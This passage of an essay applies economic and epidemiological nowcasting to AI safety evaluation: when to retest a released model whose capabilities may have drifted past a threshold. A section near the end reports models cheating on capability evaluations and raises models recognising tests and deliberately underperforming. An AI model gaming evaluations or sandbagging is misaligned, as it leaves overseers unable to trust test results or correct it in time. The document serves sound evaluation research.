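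At release, a formal evaluation gives *x* = 2, or 4 hours, with a variance of 0.25. That variance is realistic, since METR's 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a variance of about 0.29 on this scale, and GPT-5's interval corresponds to about 0.27.

After five months without new data, the estimate has drifted to 2.5, or 5.7 hours, and the variance has grown to 0.40. A public result then suggests a horizon of 8 hours, or *y* = 3. The Kalman update used for GDP gives this signal a weight of

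$$K = \frac{0.40}{0.40+0.60} = 0.4$$

and the new estimate and variance are

$$2.5 + 0.4 \times (3.0-2.5) = 2.7, \qquad (1-0.4)\times 0.40 = 0.24$$

The estimate is now about 6.5 hours. Suppose that the developer's policy demands stronger safeguards above 10 hours, which is 3.32 on the logarithmic scale. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the chance that the model has crossed this capability threshold is

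$$P(x > 3.32) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{3.32 - \text{estimate}}{\sqrt{\text{variance}}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

| Situation | Estimate (hours) | 95% range (hours) | Chance of exceeding 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 4.0 | 2.0 to 7.9 | 0.4% |
| Five months later, no new data | 5.7 | 2.4 to 13.4 | 10% |
| Five months later, after the public result | 6.5 | 3.3 to 12.6 | 10% |
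| Ten months later, no new data at all | 8.0 | 2.9 to 21.9 | 33% |

The public result hardly changes the risk. It raises the estimate, which makes a crossing more likely, but also narrows the range, which makes extreme values less likely, and the two effects nearly cancel. Five months of elapsed time increases the risk about 24-fold. Drift alone would raise the chance to 5%, and growing uncertainty alone would raise it to 2%. Elapsed time can therefore justify a retest even without new reports.

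### Lower bounds and failed attempts

The calculation treated the 8-hour result as a measurement that could be too high or too low. Much of the evidence on AI models gives only a lower or an upper bound. Suppose instead that an outside group runs the model in a quickly written scaffold, counts every attempt and finds that it completes more than half of a large set of 6-hour tasks. The horizon is then at least 6 hours, and it might be higher with a better scaffold.

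The right way to use this lower-bound signal is to discard the part of the distribution below 6 hours and rescale the rest. Before the result, the nowcast gave a 45% chance of a horizon above 6 hours and a 9.7% chance of one above 10. Afterwards the chance of exceeding 10 hours is

$$\frac{0.097}{0.447} \approx 22\%$$

A nowcaster who entered the result as an ordinary measurement of 6 hours would get 5% instead, halving the estimated risk when the evidence should more than double it.

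An unimpressive success should barely change the nowcast. If the group had shown only that the horizon was at least 3 hours, the chance of a crossing would rise from 9.7% to 10.5%. Treating this lower bound as a measurement of 3 hours would wrongly cut the chance to under 1%. This mistake is easy to make with academic papers that test a strong model in a weak scaffold.

The outside group might also have made an error, such as leaving a solution where the agent could find it. If a report like the group's is a fifth as likely for a model below 6 hours as for one above it, the chance of a crossing is 17% rather than 22%.

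A model's failure at a task is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability when a capable model would probably have succeeded. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two possible rates of harmful output, one twice the other. A run of 520 prompts without any harmful output lowers the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower by only 23% if the higher rate is one in 1,000, but by about 93% if it is one in 100.

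A skilled team can learn much more from each attempt. Suppose that a retest would raise an alarm for 90% of models above the threshold and for 10% of those below it. If it raises no alarm after the five quiet months, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold falls from 10% to about 1%. If the team rushed its elicitation and would catch only half of the models above the threshold, the chance falls only to about 6%.

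### How fast a released model improves

The drift is the least certain input, and its uncertainty matters more than the noise in any of the public results. At 0.1 a month, the horizon doubles every ten months, less than half as fast as METR found for successive new models since 2023. The chance of a crossing after five months would be 2% with no drift and 31% with a drift of 0.2.

Some evidence suggests that the drift is small. In an early experiment, METR (2024) found that OpenAI's own post-training raised GPT-4's score as an agent by 26 percentage points. METR's further work on the agent added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to get once a developer has competently trained a model for such work, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. One participant in the online discussion *we are likely in an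 ai overhang and this is bad* guesses that the gap between what models can do and what people get out of them has shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. Developers now use reinforcement learning to bring out the easiest abilities to reach, so outsiders have less left to find.

The main argument for a larger drift is that users may be able to afford more tokens. In AISI's hacking tests, a 20-fold increase in tokens raised the best models' 80% horizon sevenfold, or about 0.65 doublings of the horizon for each doubling of the token budget. If the 50% horizon responds similarly, the budget users can afford needs to double only every six and a half months to produce a drift of 0.1 doublings a month. Falling token prices alone could be enough. AISI also found that the newest models kept improving beyond 100 million tokens.

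Eli and Joel found too little data to estimate the trend in enhancements, and public signals alone would correct a wrong drift only slowly. In the example, the 8-hour result was half a doubling above the prediction, but the typical miss is a whole doubling. If misses kept averaging half a doubling in the same direction, it would take about 16 of them for the average to be two standard errors from zero. With one signal every five months, that would take more than six years. Nowcasters therefore need to pool evidence from many models or run experiments.

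### The delay before people find a model's best use

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote about the release of GPT-4 that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the model could do, and that people would collectively discover it in the coming years (quoted in Willison, 2023). A nowcaster can treat the time from a model's release to the discovery of its best use as a reporting delay. The ability exists at release, just as a case of dengue exists before the clinic reports it, but the public record of it fills in slowly.

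The reporting triangle would have a row for each model and a column for each month since its release. Each cell would contain the total gain in the best known time horizon, measured in doublings. Suppose that older models, on average, had made 40% of their two-year gain within three months. If a new model has gained 0.5 doublings in its first three months, the estimate of its two-year gain is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.40} = 1.25 \text{ doublings}$$

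which would take a horizon of 4 hours to 9.5. The known horizon today is only 5.7 hours. For a student who relies on published tools, that is the relevant figure. A skilled criminal group may already have found part of the remaining gain and kept it secret, so its nowcast should lie somewhere between the two.

Estimating the delay would require a dated history of improvements for many models. It would record when somebody first achieved each improvement, which scaffold and budget they used, and when the public learned of it. It would also need a rough count of the people trying. A partial record exists for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose best public score on SWE-bench Verified apparently rose from 49% to 62.2% within about ten weeks.

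Two problems would make the triangle harder to interpret than a triangle for disease. First, most developers and researchers move to a newer model within months, so an old model may stop improving only because nobody is working on it. Second, some techniques improve every model at once. A better scaffold published in March may improve models of all ages that month, so a statistician has to separate the effect of the date from the effect of a model's age.

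An experiment could fill in much of the triangle without waiting. Testers would run each of ten models on the same 40 tasks in four scaffolds, the best public one from each of four successive quarters. At $10 an attempt, one attempt at each combination would cost $16,000, plus staff time. The results would show how much each quarter's public methods added to each model. The measured gains would probably be too small, because the experiment would leave out secret methods and few people would have tuned the newer scaffolds to the older models.

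### Setting a trigger

A retest is worth paying for when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, derives a rule of this kind for companies that have to decide when to replace the models behind their sales and demand forecasts. With the terms adapted to AI testing, the rule is to retest when

$$q \times K \times L > c$$

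Here *q* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *K* is the number of months until the next scheduled test, *L* is the avoidable loss in each month that a crossing goes unnoticed, and *c* is the cost of the test.

Suppose a full retest costs $150,000, an unnoticed crossing costs $1 million a month and the next scheduled test is three months away. The trigger is then

$$q > \frac{150{,}000}{3 \times 1{,}000{,}000} = 5\%$$

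In the worked example without new data, the probability is 4.0% after three months and 6.5% after four, so the developer should run the retest in the fourth month. If a small retest costs $15,000 and catches only 60% of crossings, it is worth running once the probability passes 0.8%, which happens after one month.

The formula counts only avoidable losses, which Katz defines by what the organisation will do after the alarm rather than the best thing it could do. If a developer has already decided to keep selling the model unchanged whatever the result, the test prevents no loss and its value under the formula is zero. A test is worth more if it leads to action within a week than if a committee doesn't review the results for two months.

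The rule is less useful for catastrophes. If an unnoticed crossing could cost $1 billion a month, the trigger falls to 0.005%, far below the release-day nowcast of 0.4%. The developer would have to test constantly, and the exact timing would depend on the extreme tail of the normal curve, which nobody has checked. With losses that large, a developer probably should not rely at all on assuming that a model lacks the capability. It could install the safeguards in advance and use the nowcast to decide which models its limited staff should test first. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that applies a similar idea within one evaluation by running more attempts where the result is uncertain and stopping where it is already precise.

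Experts disagree about how much fixed schedules should matter. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists who did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but generally thought that substantive new evidence, and not just a fixed schedule, should trigger updates. Stelling and colleagues warn against making tests depend on somebody noticing a jump in capability, because by then the jump may already be too large for the developer's safeguards.

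Katz's experiments give some support to checking on a fixed schedule. On 47,982 monthly data series, a simple error monitor did no better than a fixed schedule with the same number of checks. A more elaborate trigger beat its matching schedule, but in one of the clearest results it reduced the error by only 0.4%. Replacing the model made little difference on most of these series, so better timing could not help much. Missing the crossing of a capability threshold could matter far more, but comparing a proposed trigger with a fixed schedule that makes the same number of checks is still a fair test.

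A trigger based on the nowcast's probability avoids part of this dispute. The probability rises over time, so it eventually triggers a test even if nobody notices anything. With no signals and a constant drift, the rule schedules tests at fixed intervals. A strong lower-bound signal brings the next test forward.

### Nobody will publish the final figure

Economists and epidemiologists eventually learn how accurate their nowcasts were. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) tests nowcasts of Singapore's GDP against published figures, and the selected models were significantly more accurate than a random-walk forecast of growth. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) scores models that estimate each coronavirus variant's share of current infections. One model did consistently worse than a basic reference model in the US outside California.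 Researchers could discover this only because laboratories later sequenced more of the samples.

No agency will ever publish a model's capability ceiling, because each test covers only the methods its testers tried. A nowcaster may learn that an estimate was too low if somebody gets more out of the model, but can never fully confirm that the model could do no more. Jackson and colleagues describe a related difficulty for models of catastrophic risk. Researchers usually validate a risk model against past disasters, but these models exist to prevent disasters that have not yet happened.

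The best substitute is to retest old models on a schedule, using the best methods then available. Before each retest, the nowcaster records an estimate and a range. The retest result then serves the same purpose as the revised GDP figure. It measures what a competent team can get out of the model now, which is what most decisions depend on, though it doesn't measure the model's ceiling.

METR came close to doing this in January 2026, when it moved to a larger task suite and new testing software. It re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some were no longer publicly available, some needed major changes to the scaffold, and others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. The estimates changed a lot, mainly because of the new tasks and random noise. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the model hadn't become less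 capable. A retest meant to detect real gains has to use the original tasks and run the original scaffold alongside the new one as a control.

METR also reran five models on the original tasks in the new software, which gives an idea of the noise in a retest. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, and the other three changed by 17% or less. The typical change in either direction was about 0.36 doublings, or a factor of 1.3, and the average change was close to zero. A 20% gain for a single model in a retest like this could easily be noise, but an average gain of half a doubling across ten models would stand out clearly.

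In the worked example, suppose that a full retest has an error variance of 0.25, the same as the release test. The nowcast's own variance is 0.24, so the result should fall within

$$2.7 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.24+0.25} \approx 2.7 \pm 1.4$$

or between 2.5 and 17 hours, 95% of the time. One retest therefore says little about whether the nowcasting method works. With 20 models and independent errors, the average miss would have a standard error of 0.16 doublings, small enough to reveal a consistent bias of half a doubling. The nowcaster could also count how many results fell outside their ranges, the check that exposed overconfident disease models.

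The retest also improves the estimate for the individual model. If the result is exactly the 6.5 hours that the nowcast predicted, the variance falls to 0.12 and the chance of a crossing falls from 10% to 4%. The true reduction in uncertainty would be smaller if both tests used the same tasks, because an unusually easy set would make both results too high.

For this to work, developers would have to keep old models available to testers after withdrawing them from sale. Testers would also need to keep the tasks secret. An old model can't have memorised a task written after it was trained, but a new scaffold may contain the answer, and an agent with a web browser may look it up.

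A less demanding substitute uses the results of many models at once. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) grouped thousands of models by the compute used to train the base model. For each amount of compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of fine-tuned versions exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the expected 98%. On a mathematics benchmark, the boundary kept rising. Testing models that made up about a fifth of the total size gave nearly the same boundary as testing all of them.

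This gives an idea of what outsiders can achieve with a model of a certain size, and a warning when they start to exceed that level. But it is only an upper limit on what most people have done so far, and Zhang and colleagues note that a new type of training could move it. The six benchmarks also consist of questions rather than long agent tasks. The maths result is a reason to expect abilities in fields where answers can be checked to keep outgrowing such limits.

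Jackson and colleagues suggest validating the components of a risk model separately as another partial check. For a capability nowcast, one could measure the drift with the scaffold experiment, and the noise of each public signal by comparing past signals with later retests. These checks would make a bad component easier to find, but passing them would not prove that the whole nowcast is right.

### Gaming, jumps and the danger of publishing

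A developer that pays for retests benefits from a low estimate, and once it knows the trigger, it can lower the estimate by assuming a smaller drift. In the example, cutting the drift from 0.1 to zero would delay the retest from the fourth month to the fourteenth. Someone other than the developer should therefore set the drift and the signals before the results are in. Jackson and colleagues' participants thought that developers might have to produce a baseline risk model, but that independent evaluators should be able to challenge it. They also thought that no organisation should both advise and audit a developer.

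Developers can also game the data. *How to game the METR plot*, an online essay, argues that the shape of METR's fitted curve almost guarantees that a new model will continue the trend if it solves one more task. A developer could raise a model's score by training it on a few similar tasks, without improving its general ability. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Kaur raises the opposite possibility, that a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. More tests of the same kind would then add little information, because one hidden decision would affect all the results. Nowcasters can reduce these problems by using private tasks and comparing test results with real use, but the method would fail if a model hid its abilities everywhere.

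Sudden jumps are a weakness of the worked example, which assumes many small gains. Suppose that every month there is also a 3% chance that someone finds a technique that adds 1.5 doublings, nearly tripling the horizon. The chance of at least one such discovery in five months is 14%. If it happens, the model has an 86% chance of being above 10 hours. The overall chance of a crossing is then

$$0.14 \times 0.86 + 0.86 \times 0.097 \approx 20\%$$

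This is twice the original figure, although it is still most likely that nothing unusual happens. Jumps are a good reason to use distributions with longer tails and to monitor new techniques closely. The nowcast is still useful despite them, but a calm period is weaker evidence of safety than the simple version implies. Goemans and colleagues write that decisions about frontier safety can't yet rely heavily on forecasting. That is a good reason to use a nowcast to decide when to test, not to replace the test.

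Differences between fields limit how widely one estimate applies. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. AISI found that even within one field, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A nowcaster therefore needs a separate latent variable for each field that matters, such as hacking or biology.

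The fields aren't independent, since a model that becomes better at writing malware probably also becomes better at avoiding detection. But estimating the correlation between every pair of fields takes more data than anyone has. Jackson and colleagues note that five parameters have ten pairwise correlations, and ten parameters have 45. A practical compromise is to use one shared factor, like the New York Fed's global factor, plus a separate term for each field.

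It is also hard to tell how much better users have become at getting a model to do work that is hard to score. The participant in the overhang discussion suggests a cautious assumption: with better elicitation, a model could do as well on such work as on the checkable tasks it trained on. This would be too high as a best estimate for biology or medicine, where AISI's results suggest that extra tokens help less, but it could still serve as the upper end of the range.

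Publishing a nowcast can also help people who want to misuse a model. A table of old models ranked by recent gains in hacking would show attackers which ones to download, and a description of the best scaffold would save them months of work. But outsiders can't check an estimate without some of the evidence. Most of Jackson and colleagues' participants who discussed this wanted to share general findings widely and give detailed scenarios and parameters only to trusted technical bodies. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a risk in good faith before fixing it, since a company that fears a lawsuit may avoid looking for risks.

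The developer of a closed model can add safeguards before publishing a new estimate, as software companies fix security flaws before disclosing them, but the developer of an open-weight model can't add them to copies people have already downloaded. Defenders may still benefit from knowing that attacks have become easier, so an evaluator could publish the new estimate and its range promptly while keeping the scaffold and the successful attack methods private.
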